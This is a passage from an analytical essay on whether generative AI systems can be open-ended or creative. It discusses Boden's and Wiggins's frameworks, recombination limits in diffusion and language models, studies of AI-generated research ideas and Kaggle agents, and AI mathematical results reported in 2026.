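Proponents of the argument acknowledge an important exception, which is that fine-tuning may push a model away from the human patterns it learned. Rewards for correct or fast programs don't depend on resemblance to human work, so the exception may cover a good share of current systems.

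Checking whether an agent has transformed a space is also hard. Franceschelli and Musolesi hold that the output alone is enough to identify the kind of creativity, which conflicts with Wiggins's point that different processes can look the same from outside. They admit that testing for transformation is an open and possibly unsolvable problem, because whoever designs the test must first think of the extra dimension that the system is supposed to discover. The evidence therefore supports the claim that nobody has clearly shown agents transforming a space better than the claim that agents cannot do so.

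They also examine the process behind the output and find that agents lack intrinsic motivation, continual learning and intentionality. The definition of open-endedness based on novelty and learnability depends only on what an observer can predict, so whether creativity requires intention is a separate question. Continual learning matters more directly to open-endedness, since an agent's language model usually retains nothing from one job to the next.

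### Kahl's test for evaluative control

In a 2026 paper, Kahl bases the distinction on evaluation alone. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the evaluative function that a system $S$ uses to choose among policies, or ways of acting, and let $\mathcal{O}(S)$ be everything that the system can operate on. Kahl calls the system epistemically generative if

$$\mathcal{L} \in \mathcal{O}(S)$$

and if its operations on $\mathcal{L}$ arise within the system and respond to evidence. According to Kahl, contemporary AI systems fail this test because they select policies by external criteria that they don't revise. New behavior, skilled composition and greater scale make no difference, since all of them are possible under a fixed $\mathcal{L}$. In a companion article, Kahl accordingly classes generative AI as procedurally rather than epistemically generative.

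Suppose the melody generator has to write laments, for which a flat, repetitive line may be best. The rule about a single highest note rejects the good laments, and the generator scores badly. Kahl argues that such a failure counts only as poor performance under the rule, and can't count as evidence against it unless something in the system can revise the rule.

The test leads to a regress. To revise $\mathcal{L}$ in response to evidence, a system needs a second evaluative function to weigh that evidence. If the second function is fixed, the system is still optimizing under a fixed standard, only one level higher. If it isn't fixed, revising it raises the same problem. Wiggins's higher-level search avoids this by keeping the original $E$ in place. People presumably face the same regress when they revise their standards, so a test that required control at every level would probably exclude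 them too.

### Do open-ended systems need new goals and criteria?

AlphaGo is an awkward case for premise 2. The board, the legal moves and the rule for winning stayed the same throughout its training, yet Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended. The artifacts here are the successive policies that training produced. Human experts found them novel because they included winning moves that professionals would seldom have played. The policies were also learnable, because people who studied AlphaGo's play could improve their results against it, but AlphaGo kept finding new policies that beat people who had learned from the earlier ones.

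Much of this came from self-play, in which a program trains against versions of itself. Whenever AlphaGo improved, its opponent improved too, so what it took to win kept changing even though the rule for winning stayed fixed. Most loops that search for better programs don't work this way. The tests for a sorting program, for example, don't get harder as the program gets faster.

AlphaGo does not show that a fixed frame can support novelty forever. Go is a finite game with a perfect way to play, even if nobody knows it, so improvement has a limit. Hughes and colleagues add that people found AlphaGo's policies novel and learnable largely because people had invented the game. They also doubt that this kind of self-play alone could discover new science that combines insights from distant fields.

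Zhu and Van Roy's example of infinitely many switches, however, shows that a fixed frame can be enough in theory. The more immediate limit for systems like AlphaGo and AdA seems to be the size of the world in which the criterion applies.

Biological evolution raises a different problem for premise 2. It has no goals, and its basic criterion, that organisms survive long enough to reproduce, has stayed the same for billions of years. Yet it has produced new primitives such as eyes and limbs. Boden points out that large mutations are very likely to be lethal, so major changes of bodily form came from many small steps, few if any of which would count as transformations on their own.

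Evolution does not examine its own rules either. Wiggins reserves transformational creativity for creators that are in some sense aware of the rules they apply, and classes happy accidents separately as "serendipitous" creativity. By that standard evolution is not transformationally creative, even though open-endedness researchers started from it as their model. Deliberate restructuring therefore can't be a requirement for open-endedness.

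A defender of premise 2 could reply that evolution does need new criteria in a looser sense, because living things keep changing what it takes to survive. That is true, but it makes the premise much weaker. A system would then need only a continuing supply of new problems, and it can get them under a fixed criterion if its earlier products become part of the world that later ones have to cope with.

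The argument that systems need new primitives is harder to dismiss. Boden describes critics of evolutionary computing who accept that a program can improve an existing light sensor but deny that it could ever originate one, because the programmer decides in advance what kinds of data the program can receive. If light isn't among them, mutation and selection cannot produce a light sensor.

An experiment at the University of Sussex is a partial counterexample. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to design oscillators, circuits that produce a regular signal, and tested the candidates in real hardware. The algorithm arrived at a circuit that worked as a primitive radio receiver, picking up a signal from a nearby computer monitor and modifying it. The circuit's behavior also depended on the order in which the researchers had set some switches and on a soldering iron left plugged in on a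 workbench.

The new capacity came from physical features of the laboratory that the researchers had not taken into account, without anyone giving the algorithm a new goal or criterion. A melody generator that exists only in software has no such physical features to use. However, the result was an accident, and Boden doubts that anyone could confidently set out to evolve a new sensor this way. It is also a single new element, whereas an open-ended process would have to keep producing new elements and building on them.

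### Where the system ends

Under premise 3, goals, criteria and primitives come from outside the system, but what counts as outside depends on where the system's boundary lies. Even a scientist who works alone learned language, mathematics and a sense of what makes a good explanation from other people. Wiggins writes that "no natural creative systems exist in isolation", and treats $R$ as something a community agrees on.

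Boden's discussion of BACON shows how easily the comparison becomes unfair. BACON was a family of programs, developed from the mid-1970s, that rediscovered results such as Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from historical data. Its programmers had told it to look for mathematical relationships and to try the simplest first. Critics complained that the programmers had supplied the questions, and Boden agrees that the greater achievement was to ask whether mathematics could describe physical events at all. But nearly every physicist since Galileo has also inherited that question, so a standard that disqualifies BACON for inheriting it would disqualify most physicists too.

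The boundary of an AI system is just as flexible. Wiggins and Forth apply the same framework to mechanisms inside one mind, to a performer together with their software, and to a whole society. Suppose a language model writes melodies, a checker keeps those with a single highest note, and a script retrains the model on the ones that pass. The selection and the new training data come from outside if the system is the model alone, but if it includes the checker and the script, the system selects its own output and changes itself. Hughes and colleagues' concession about periodic retraining also suggests that the answer depends on where the boundary is drawn.

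A wider boundary doesn't remove every difficulty. It brings the rule about a single highest note inside the system, but retraining still can't change that rule. Kahl's test depends on what a system can operate on, so a checker that nothing in the system can edit fails the test whether it is inside or outside the boundary.

Whether a system sets its own goals can depend on whether its users count as part of it. Mathematicians using AlphaEvolve kept revising the questions they gave it. Together with AlphaEvolve, they formed a system that changed its own goals and criteria, which AlphaEvolve did not do alone. A fair comparison would be between a model and one person, or between a model with its users and a scientific community.

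Even in a fair comparison, people differ from most AI systems in that they can argue with the standards they inherit. Doctors reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for telling them that washing their hands would prevent a deadly fever in new mothers, but medicine eventually changed. In most AI systems, the output can't change the evaluator that shapes it unless a person steps in. Researchers can test this form of premise 3 by stating the boundary first and then checking whether anything the system produces can alter the goals, criteria or primitives it works with later.

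Not everyone thinks a system should have to pass such a test without people. Zeng (2026), in *Under What Conditions Can a Machine Be Called Genuinely Creative?*, agrees that the problem, goal and criteria in creative work are not fixed in advance, and that today's open-ended and self-modifying systems don't establish genuine creativity by themselves. But one of Zeng's ten requirements for a creative machine is "human–AI co-living", which keeps the machine accountable to the people around it. On that view, a machine that passed the test in isolation would not be genuinely creative.

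## Whether recombination limits what can be reached

Even if generative models only recombine what they learned from people, this matters for open-endedness only if it puts something out of their reach. Every English book recombines the same 26 letters, and people still write new ones that are unlike those before them. A system that could only rearrange whole paragraphs would be much more limited. What a system can reach therefore depends largely on which elements it combines and how it finds the few combinations worth having.

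### The span claim

The strictest version of the claim is that a model cannot produce anything outside the span of its data. In linear algebra, the span of a set of vectors is everything one can make by scaling and adding them.

Recombination provably limits what one very simple kind of image generator can produce. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate images starting from noise. They proved that if the denoiser, the part that removes the noise, can only perform linear operations, the images follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data. If the training data is 1,000 photos of faces, every output is therefore the average face plus a weighted mixture of the photos' differences from that average.

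Practical models aren't linear, so critics usually mean something looser. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, compare language models to N-gram models, which predict a token by looking up the preceding N−1 tokens in a table. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion possible triples, so no table could cover a context of thousands of tokens, and a language model has to compress the table. As the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told them, compression gives a nonzero probability to some sequences that never occurred in the data.

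Budd and Scarfe accept that this produces new combinations, but they call the result "quasi-creativity" because the model fills the gaps between known sequences without deeply understanding the ideas in them. They add that the novelty is accidental, because a model with the lowest possible training loss would have memorised its data perfectly. On this view, a real model resembles someone who tries to write out *The Lord of the Rings* from memory and makes mistakes.

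That may explain where the novelty comes from, but it doesn't imply a limit on how far the novelty can go. It also applies only to pretraining, not to training with rewards.

There are two standard replies to the span claim. One is that a language model gives every string some probability. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities:

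$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Since $e^{z_i}$ is always positive, every token has a nonzero probability. So does every string that fits in the context window, including proofs that nobody has found yet and a vast amount of nonsense.

The other reply is that a few basic parts can be combined into any program. Engineers can build any logic circuit from copies of a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both of its inputs are 1. In 1936, Alan Turing described a machine that has only a few basic operations but can run any algorithm if it has enough memory. A model that has learned to write ordinary code has the parts for every possible algorithm, including those that no human has thought of.

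So the span claim, taken literally, is false for models that write text or code. However, the software that samples from a model often excludes some strings. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least, say, 0.95. If a proof needs a token that ranks 51st at some step, a model restricted to the top 50 will never write that proof, however many times someone runs it. This limit comes from a sampling setting, which the developer can change.

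### The cost of finding a string

A positive probability can be too small to matter in practice. Suppose a theorem has a 1,000-token proof, and the model gives each correct token the same probability $p$ given the earlier ones. The chance of sampling the whole proof in one attempt is $p^{1000}$.

| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole proof | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
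| 0.9 | about $10^{-46}$ | about $6 \times 10^{45}$ |
| 0.99 | about 4 in 100,000 | about 23,000 |
| 0.999 | about 37% | about 3 |

At 0.9 per token, a billion computers each making a billion attempts per second would need about $10^{20}$ years. At 0.99, a laboratory could easily make the 23,000 attempts needed, provided it had a way to identify the correct one.

These figures are for one exact string. The chance of success is higher because most theorems have many proofs, and any proof can be worded in many ways. But even a billion billion equally likely versions would only raise the chance from about $10^{-46}$ to about $10^{-28}$.

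Real probabilities are also uneven. If 990 of the tokens are routine, at 0.999 each, and the other ten are surprising, at 0.01 each, the chance of producing the whole sequence is about $4 \times 10^{-21}$. The ten surprising tokens account for almost all of that improbability, so a model can be predictable most of the time and still write something new. Budd and Scarfe discuss a 2024 paper by Timothy Nguyen of DeepMind, who found that a small language model's predictions agreed 78% of the time with simple N-gram rules, drawn from a bank of just under 400. They point out that a person who could depart from such rules for only one word in five could still write creative stories.

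Selecting partial results can make an infeasible search feasible without changing the model. Suppose an evaluator can recognise a correct beginning after every 100 tokens, so the search can keep it and continue from there. If the model has a 0.9 probability of getting each token right, each stretch of 100 takes about 38,000 attempts on average, and the whole proof takes about 380,000.

Such an evaluator is hard to find. A proof checker can confirm that each step is valid, but not that it leads toward the theorem. Training with rewards can raise the probabilities themselves, but retraining can also make rare outputs even rarer.

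### How image models combine patches

Researchers have a complete account of how some small image generators combine what they have learned, but they don't yet have one for language models. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) begins with the puzzle that a perfectly trained diffusion model should only be able to copy its training images.

In the ideal case, the model compares the current noisy picture $x$ with every training image $y_i$ and gives each one a weight:

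$$W_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,y_i\rVert^2 / 2(1-\bar\alpha)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(-\lVert x-\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,y_j\rVert^2 / 2(1-\bar\alpha)\right)}$$

Here $\bar\alpha$ rises from about 0, when the picture is pure noise, to 1, when no noise is left. The weight is the probability that $x$ is a noisy version of $y_i$. Each step moves the picture toward the training images in proportion to their weights. As the picture gets closer to one training image, that image's weight grows, so the process ends in an exact copy of it.

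Convolutional networks, a common type of image network, can't carry out this ideal procedure because they are local and equivariant. Locality means the network computes the change to each pixel from a small window around it, and equivariance means it applies the same rule everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible procedure under these two restrictions. It uses the same kind of formula but compares small patches instead of whole images, and a patch can match training patches from any position. One part of the picture may copy the sleeve of one shirt while a distant part copies the collar of another. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic.

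They also proved that each pixel in a finished picture has exactly the value at the center of some training patch, and that the area around that pixel resembles that patch more than any other patch in the training data.

Their simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white, and a window of three by three pixels. A picture is then permitted if each pixel matches the majority color of the nine pixels in its window. Vertical stripes satisfy this rule if every stripe is at least two pixels wide. Nearly five million such patterns fit in a picture 32 pixels wide whose edges wrap around, and stripes are only one kind of permitted picture. In this case, recombination allows a practically unlimited number of arrangements, but none can contain a gray pixel because neither training image does.

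To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave trained networks and their own equations the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures one by one. They measured the window size from the trained networks, but the equations otherwise involved no training. The median $r^2$, the share of variation that the theory accounts for, was between about 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and dataset. The equations also reproduced errors such as trousers with three legs. Late in generation, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so each region becomes a leg or not without information about how many legs there are elsewhere.

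The patch theory works less well for networks with attention, which lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. Its median $r^2$ for one such network was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the theory that the model simply memorises. The network's pictures often looked like a coherent object carved out of the predicted mosaic. Many widely used image generators rely on attention, so the patch theory only partly explains them.

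Other researchers disagree about where the locality comes from. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute it to correlations between pixels in the training images, because the best linear denoiser is similarly local even though it isn't a convolutional network. Levine and Weiss argue that neither explanation is enough. They trained slightly different versions of one network on the same 1,000 photos of faces. The standard version made new, fairly realistic faces. A version in which each output pixel depended on a larger area mostly copied the training photos, and one with a smaller area produced distorted faces. The data was the same, so its statistics can't explain the difference. Reducing the network's capacity without changing the area made the faces blurry, so locality isn't the whole explanation either.

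Locality can also let a model generate arrangements that are not in its training data. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025), a local model trained only on images of single objects could generate images with up to five. A standard model trained on the same images generated only one object, even when the researchers asked for more.

Even if a generated picture is a mosaic, its pieces often can't be traced to individual sources. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested this by removing one image, person or artist at a time from the training data and generating the same picture again. They used models specially built from many parts, so they could switch off every part that had trained on the removed material. The more images a model had trained on, the less any single removal changed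 its pictures. In a test with pure black-and-white images of digits, 14 of 3,731 pictures stayed exactly the same whichever source they removed, though these pictures still depended on the training data as a whole. With enough data, then, a model seems to recombine patterns that many images share.

### Novelty and usefulness in a small test world

Image models show that recombination can produce enormous variety, but variety matters only if some of it is useful. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) measured both in *Combinatorial Creativity*. They represented concepts as points in a graph and the relations between them as labeled links, then trained language models on the individual links. They then asked the models to connect two distant concepts by a path that used certain labels and avoided others.

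The novelty of a path $P$ with $h$ links is

$$N(P) = \alpha_h h + \alpha_r S(P)$$

where $S(P)$ is the average surprise of its labels, which is higher for rarer labels. The utility is

$$U(P) = (1+\alpha_I |I|)(1+\alpha_X |X|)$$

if the path is valid and obeys every constraint, and 0 otherwise. $|I|$ is the number of required labels, $|X|$ is the number of forbidden ones, and the $\alpha$ terms are adjustable weights. A model's creativity score is its average value of $N \times U$.

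Suppose all the weights are 1 and a path has three links, whose labels make up a half, a quarter and an eighth of all the labels in the graph. Its novelty is 3 plus an average surprise of about 1.4. With one required label and one forbidden label, its utility is 4, so it scores about 17.5, or 0 if it uses the forbidden label.

Creativity scores improved with model size and training. But as Schapiro and colleagues added constraints, the paths became less novel, to about the same degree in models with 1 million, 10 million and 100 million parameters. The smaller models failed mostly by inventing points or links that did not exist. The largest model made far fewer of these mistakes, and invalid paths caused nearly as many of its failures as they did. The researchers suggest that this trade-off may explain why language models propose research ideas that are original but often impractical, and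 conclude that it casts doubt on the long-term creative potential of such models in their current form.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Adding constraints never makes more paths acceptable, so even a perfect searcher could not find a more novel acceptable path than it could without them. Schapiro and colleagues relate the trade-off to an earlier mathematical limit on combinatorial creativity in general. Attributing it to language models would require knowing how far their paths fall short of the best ones available. The models tested were also tiny. The model that Chambon and colleagues trained to write fast programs is 320 times larger than the biggest of them. The tested models also had to produce each path from memory, whereas a coding agent can test a candidate and try again.

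### Human invention as recombination

If recombination seriously limited what models can reach, it ought to limit people too. In *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*, the economist Brian Arthur argues that every new technology combines existing ones. The triode, a vacuum tube with three electrodes, began in the early 1900s as an attempt to detect radio signals better. Engineers combined it with standard components to make an amplifier and then an oscillator, which made modern radio possible. In a different circuit the triode worked as a switch, and engineers combined switches into logic circuits and logic circuits into early computers.

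Each combination can become a component of the next, so the set of building blocks keeps growing. The same process works inside a single invention. Arthur (2016) describes Gary Starkweather, who in 1972 was looking for a way to print images from a computer. One option was to paint them with a laser onto the drum of a Xerox machine. This created new problems, such as how to move the beam fast enough. A rotating mirror could do that, but its facets had to line up, which needed another optical solution.

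Penicillin seems to be an exception to Arthur's claim that inventions combine existing technologies, because it came from a mould. Arthur replies that turning the mould's effect into a treatment required existing methods to isolate, purify and deliver the active substance. This reply makes the claim harder to refute but less informative, because if the methods used to manufacture something count as its parent technologies, it is hard to imagine an invention that isn't a combination. Arthur admits that which parent technologies are important is partly a matter of taste.

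The second half of his theory is less helpful to defenders of generative AI. In *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009), he describes technology as growing both through recombination and through the occasional discovery of a new phenomenon, such as X-rays, which people turn into a new building block. Somebody had to run the right experiment to learn that X-rays existed, because nobody could have found this out just by rearranging nineteenth-century components.

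### What recombination does rule out

Recombination can't provide information about the world that the existing elements neither contain nor imply. A language model gives some probability to a sentence that states the correct result of an experiment nobody has run, but it also gives some to sentences that state wrong results. Nobody can tell from the sentences alone which one is true, so someone has to run the experiment. This limits any system that can't make new observations, but an agent connected to a laboratory can make them.

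Mathematics and programming are different, because the truth of a theorem or the output of a program already follows from the rules. In principle, relying on recombination therefore rules out very little in these fields, and success depends on how well the system selects among the possible combinations.

Budd and Scarfe criticise language models by arguing that if a person has to search a thousand outputs to find a good one, the person is the source of whatever is interesting in it. Their example is GPT-2, an early model that could write a decent verse of poetry in 2019, although they estimate that 99.999% of its published samples were junk. By the same reasoning, a system that does its own searching deserves more of the credit, and Budd and Scarfe do regard systems with an outside evaluator, such as AlphaEvolve, as more creative than language models alone.

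They also argue that DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go through self-play, can't have been recombining existing ideas, because nobody had given it any. It was given no human strategies, but every game it played was still a sequence of the same legal moves, just as every program is a sequence of familiar instructions. AlphaZero started with fewer human ideas than a language model does, but it found new strategies because it could search ahead and every game ended with a clear result.

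New primitives matter for a similar reason. In a programming language that can already express any algorithm, a new concept can make a program much shorter, but it never makes a new algorithm possible, because a programmer could always spell out the concept in the old terms. If the right definition cuts the 1,000-token proof to 100 tokens, then with a probability of 0.9 per token, the chance of finding it in one attempt rises from about $10^{-46}$ to about 3 in 100,000.

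## How new the output of current systems is

Even if recombination rules out very little in mathematics and programming, current systems might produce only a small part of what they could. Evidence from 2026 seems mixed. When researchers asked language models for research ideas, the models kept proposing the same few types. But AI systems also solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

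These findings conflict less than they seem to. Studies of ideas usually look at a model's typical output, including ideas that nobody would pursue, while the published mathematical results include only the successes, with a large number of failures left out.

### What kinds of ideas models propose

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares models' ideas with the ideas behind 11,683 published papers in machine learning and natural science. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. Nine models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families then each proposed a new idea based on the titles and abstracts of those earlier works.

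Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, gave every idea two labels. The first, from a set of seven, described the gap that the idea addressed, such as a missing explanation or two bodies of work that nobody had connected. The second, from a second set of seven, described the method, such as deriving a formal result or unifying existing approaches. On a test set of 150 papers, the model's labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers.

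| | Published papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas motivated by connecting separate work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Ideas that mainly synthesize existing methods | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Evenness across the seven gaps | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Evenness across the seven methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

The measure of evenness is normalized entropy,

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log_2 7}\sum_{c} P(c)\log_2 P(c)$$

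where $P(c)$ is the share of ideas with label $c$. It equals 1 if all seven labels are equally common and 0 if every idea has the same label. A model that gave 60% of its ideas one label and divided the rest equally among the other six would score about 0.71.

Chen and colleagues tested two sizes of the same model in each of three families. In all three, the larger model's choice of gaps differed more than the smaller one's from the human pattern in published papers.

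The narrowness shows up only across many ideas. Individually, the ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more specific than the published ones (an average of 2.60 against 2.56 on a scale from 0 to 3) and contained less boilerplate, so someone who asked this model for a single idea would have little reason to suspect a problem.

Part of the gap probably arises because the published ideas came from thousands of research groups, which together cover more ground than any one group. This could explain some of the difference in evenness, but not why models proposed connections so much more often, since 12.1% is already an average over all those groups.

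The prompt may matter more. It included a handful of related papers and an instruction to look for gaps across them, which encourages ideas that combine two of the papers. The human researchers had no such instruction, and they had often spent months on experiments, where people notice failures and results that don't fit. A model that has only titles and abstracts can't observe these. The study is therefore good evidence of what models do with a short reading list, but weaker evidence of what an agent with a laboratory would propose.

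### What scientists made of the ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to judge AI ideas about their own research. They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, posted after 2023. A language model extracted each paper's central puzzle, its background and the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers removed cases where the background revealed the authors' hypotheses, then asked 26 models to propose hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone. Nineteen were ordinary chat models, five were reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering, and two were research agents that could search the web.

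For each paper, the scientists who wrote it received five of the resulting hypotheses, chosen to be as different from each other as possible. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings, which covered each hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and their own willingness to adopt it. About one scientist replied for every 18 preprints, but those who replied resembled those who didn't on every characteristic that Bao and colleagues could measure.

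The ordinary chat models tended to propose similar hypotheses for the same paper. Reasoning models differed more from the chat models, from each other and from the scientists. Reasoning seems to have reduced the uniformity that older studies found in AI ideas, which is a reason to be careful with those findings.

All 26 models proposed fewer null hypotheses than the scientists. A null hypothesis claims that there is no effect or difference, for example that a new teaching method works no better than the old one. The researchers suggest that models rarely propose them because scientists rarely publish null results, so the training data contains few of them.

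This is a limit on what models tend to write, and it doesn't show that they can't write null hypotheses. A user could presumably get more of them by asking, but someone would first have to notice that they were missing.

The ratings are harder to interpret as evidence about novelty. Scientists rated only AI hypotheses, so the study has no matching scores for human ones. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own, even though they considered those ideas less novel. When they decided whether to adopt an idea, its probability of being true counted for more than twice as much as its novelty. They might well have rated an idea poorly because it departed from everything in the field.

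Bao and colleagues also checked whether software could replace the scientists as raters. They gave three models the same instructions and rating scale, and no model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any measure. The models rated most ideas slightly above the middle of the scale. Established formulas for novelty, such as counting unusual word sequences, did about as well as chance at picking which of two ideas a scientist had found more novel.

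Training on the scientists' own ratings helped a 14-billion-parameter model, which then picked the more novel of two biology ideas 69% of the time. This shows that scientists' judgements of novelty are consistent enough for a model to partly learn them. When two peer reviewers at a conference assess the same pair of submissions, they prefer the same one about 61% of the time, but that is a different task, so the figures don't show that the model is a better judge than a reviewer.

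The researchers then looked for similar effects in 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts without any null claim had been falling for years, but it rose after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and rose more in medicine, where AI use is higher. The timing fits the idea that AI is making scientists less likely to report finding no effect, though other changes in publishing during those years could also have contributed.

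### Unusual programs with ordinary scores

A proposal may turn out to be useless, so it helps to study systems that carry out their ideas. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) had agents compete in ten past contests from Kaggle, a website where people build machine-learning programs for a given task and dataset. The researchers used another of Boden's distinctions, between psychological novelty, where an idea is new to whoever had it, and historical novelty, where nobody is known to have had it before.

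In this experiment, psychological novelty meant that a program differed from the agent's own earlier attempts in the same run. Historical novelty meant that it differed from the 877 to 3,747 programs people had published for the contest. GPT-5 scored both kinds of novelty from 0 (a routine change) to 4 (a transformational one). Three people also scored 300 attempts for psychological novelty, and GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.73.

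This is a far better result than the automated judges achieved in Bao and colleagues' study. But the task was much easier, because telling whether a program uses a different algorithm from the last five takes less knowledge than deciding whether a hypothesis is new to biology.

The main agent, AIDE, always builds on the best program it has found so far. Each run was limited to eight hours and ten completed attempts. With GPT-5 as its model, AIDE's programs averaged 1.42 for historical novelty, compared with 0.74 for programs by people who had reached gold-medal standard. Yet only 21% of its runs earned a medal of any kind. Among the human medalists, programs with better medals were also more novel. For the agents, a rise in psychological novelty from one attempt to the next was almost unrelated to a rise in score.

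Bhushan and colleagues conclude that agents can explore unfamiliar solutions but can't turn them into better results. The claim about exploration is less secure than it sounds, because people submitted the medal-winning programs in the comparison after the contest had closed, when they could study what had already worked. They had good reason to follow known methods, which would lower the programs' novelty scores.

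The measure also gives credit for unhelpful differences. As a check, the researchers took programs written for one contest and scored them as entries in another that used a different kind of data. These programs averaged 2.39. The researchers argue that the agents' much lower score of 1.42 shows that their novelty was relevant to the task. This is reasonable, but since programs for the wrong problem can score even higher, some of the agents' score may reflect choices that are unusual because they are poor.

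The evidence of narrowing over time is stronger. Attempts became more similar to earlier ones as a run went on, and this happened faster for agents than for people. In runs that used the smaller model Qwen3-32B, about 75% of the agent's recorded thinking was about fundamentally different approaches at the start, compared with about 25% at the end. By then, more than half was about adjusting the current approach.

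In one run, GPT-5 had to identify diseases from photographs of cassava leaves. By its fourth attempt, it had found an approach unlike any published one. It spent the remaining six attempts refining that approach and got the same accuracy every time. It had no signal that the approach had reached its limit, and the harness didn't prompt it to look for another.

The agents' software explains some of this. A system that always builds on its best program tends to stay close to that program, whichever model it uses. But when the researchers tried three other search strategies, on a second framework with Qwen3-32B, the novelty of the attempts soon fell to a similar level with each. They suspect that other parts of the software matter more, such as the information it gives the model about earlier attempts and the changes it allows.

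GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 much stronger systems were producing the mathematical results.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Until the summer, most of AI's greatest mathematical successes were answers to open questions posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August. The pace then increased, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), which ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than mathematicians resolved between 1992 and 2025. One of them was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers, which the Anthropic employee Levent Alpöge proved in November with the help of internal Claude models.

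The largest batch came on October 6, when OpenAI published 372 mathematical results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, so it made publishable progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI counts 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. About 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a language in which software can check every step of an argument. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

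Each of OpenAI's math results took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, at a very roughly estimated cost of $100 to $1,000. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that almost all the results came from one agent with one prompt. If so, people did much less than in the AlphaEvolve experiments, where mathematicians kept revising their questions. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how many hints the other prompts contained.

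Counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results, contrary to a common suspicion that AI mainly finds counterexamples. People suspected this because a system needs only one shape to disprove a claim about all shapes, and a computer can test a great many candidates. djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI solutions to the 300 most-mentioned problems. For human solutions over the past decade, the share was a quarter.

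### Faster Fourier transforms

The discrete Fourier transform takes $N$ measurements of a signal, such as a sound recording, and computes how much of each frequency the signal contains:

$$X_k = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} x_j\, e^{-2\pi i jk/N}$$

Each of the $N$ outputs is a sum of $N$ terms, so the direct method takes about $N^2$ operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, or FFT. It transforms the even-numbered and odd-numbered measurements separately, then combines the two halves with about $N$ further operations. Each half can be split the same way, about $\log_2 N$ times in all, for a total of about $N \log_2 N$ operations. With a million measurements, that is about 20 million operations instead of a trillion.

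The FFT also speeds up multiplication. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth.limo, 2026) works through 1234 × 5678. Multiplying each digit of one number by each digit of the other and adding the products in each column gives 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32. Carrying the tens then gives 7,006,652. The number of digit products grows with the square of the numbers' length. The FFT instead converts both numbers into a form that needs only one multiplication per position, and a reverse transform recovers the column totals.

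Researchers had long wondered whether the factor of $\log N$ was necessary. In October OpenAI's model showed that it wasn't, by finding an algorithm that takes about $N (\log N)^{0.9999999999999}$ operations. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. If all else were equal, it would save less than a hundred-thousandth of one operation on a million measurements. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, likewise describes the gain as very theoretical.

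On November 24 OpenAI released a full answer. The minimum is about $N\sqrt{\log N}$, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of the logarithm. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that this holds for linear circuits, the usual theoretical model. Each step in such a circuit forms a weighted sum of two values that are already available. The proof is in Lean, and one person outside OpenAI has rebuilt and rechecked it.

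The result consists of a faster method and a proof that no circuit can do better. Testing candidate circuits could not have produced this proof, because it covers every possible circuit. The model had to find a general argument that specialists had missed for about 60 years.

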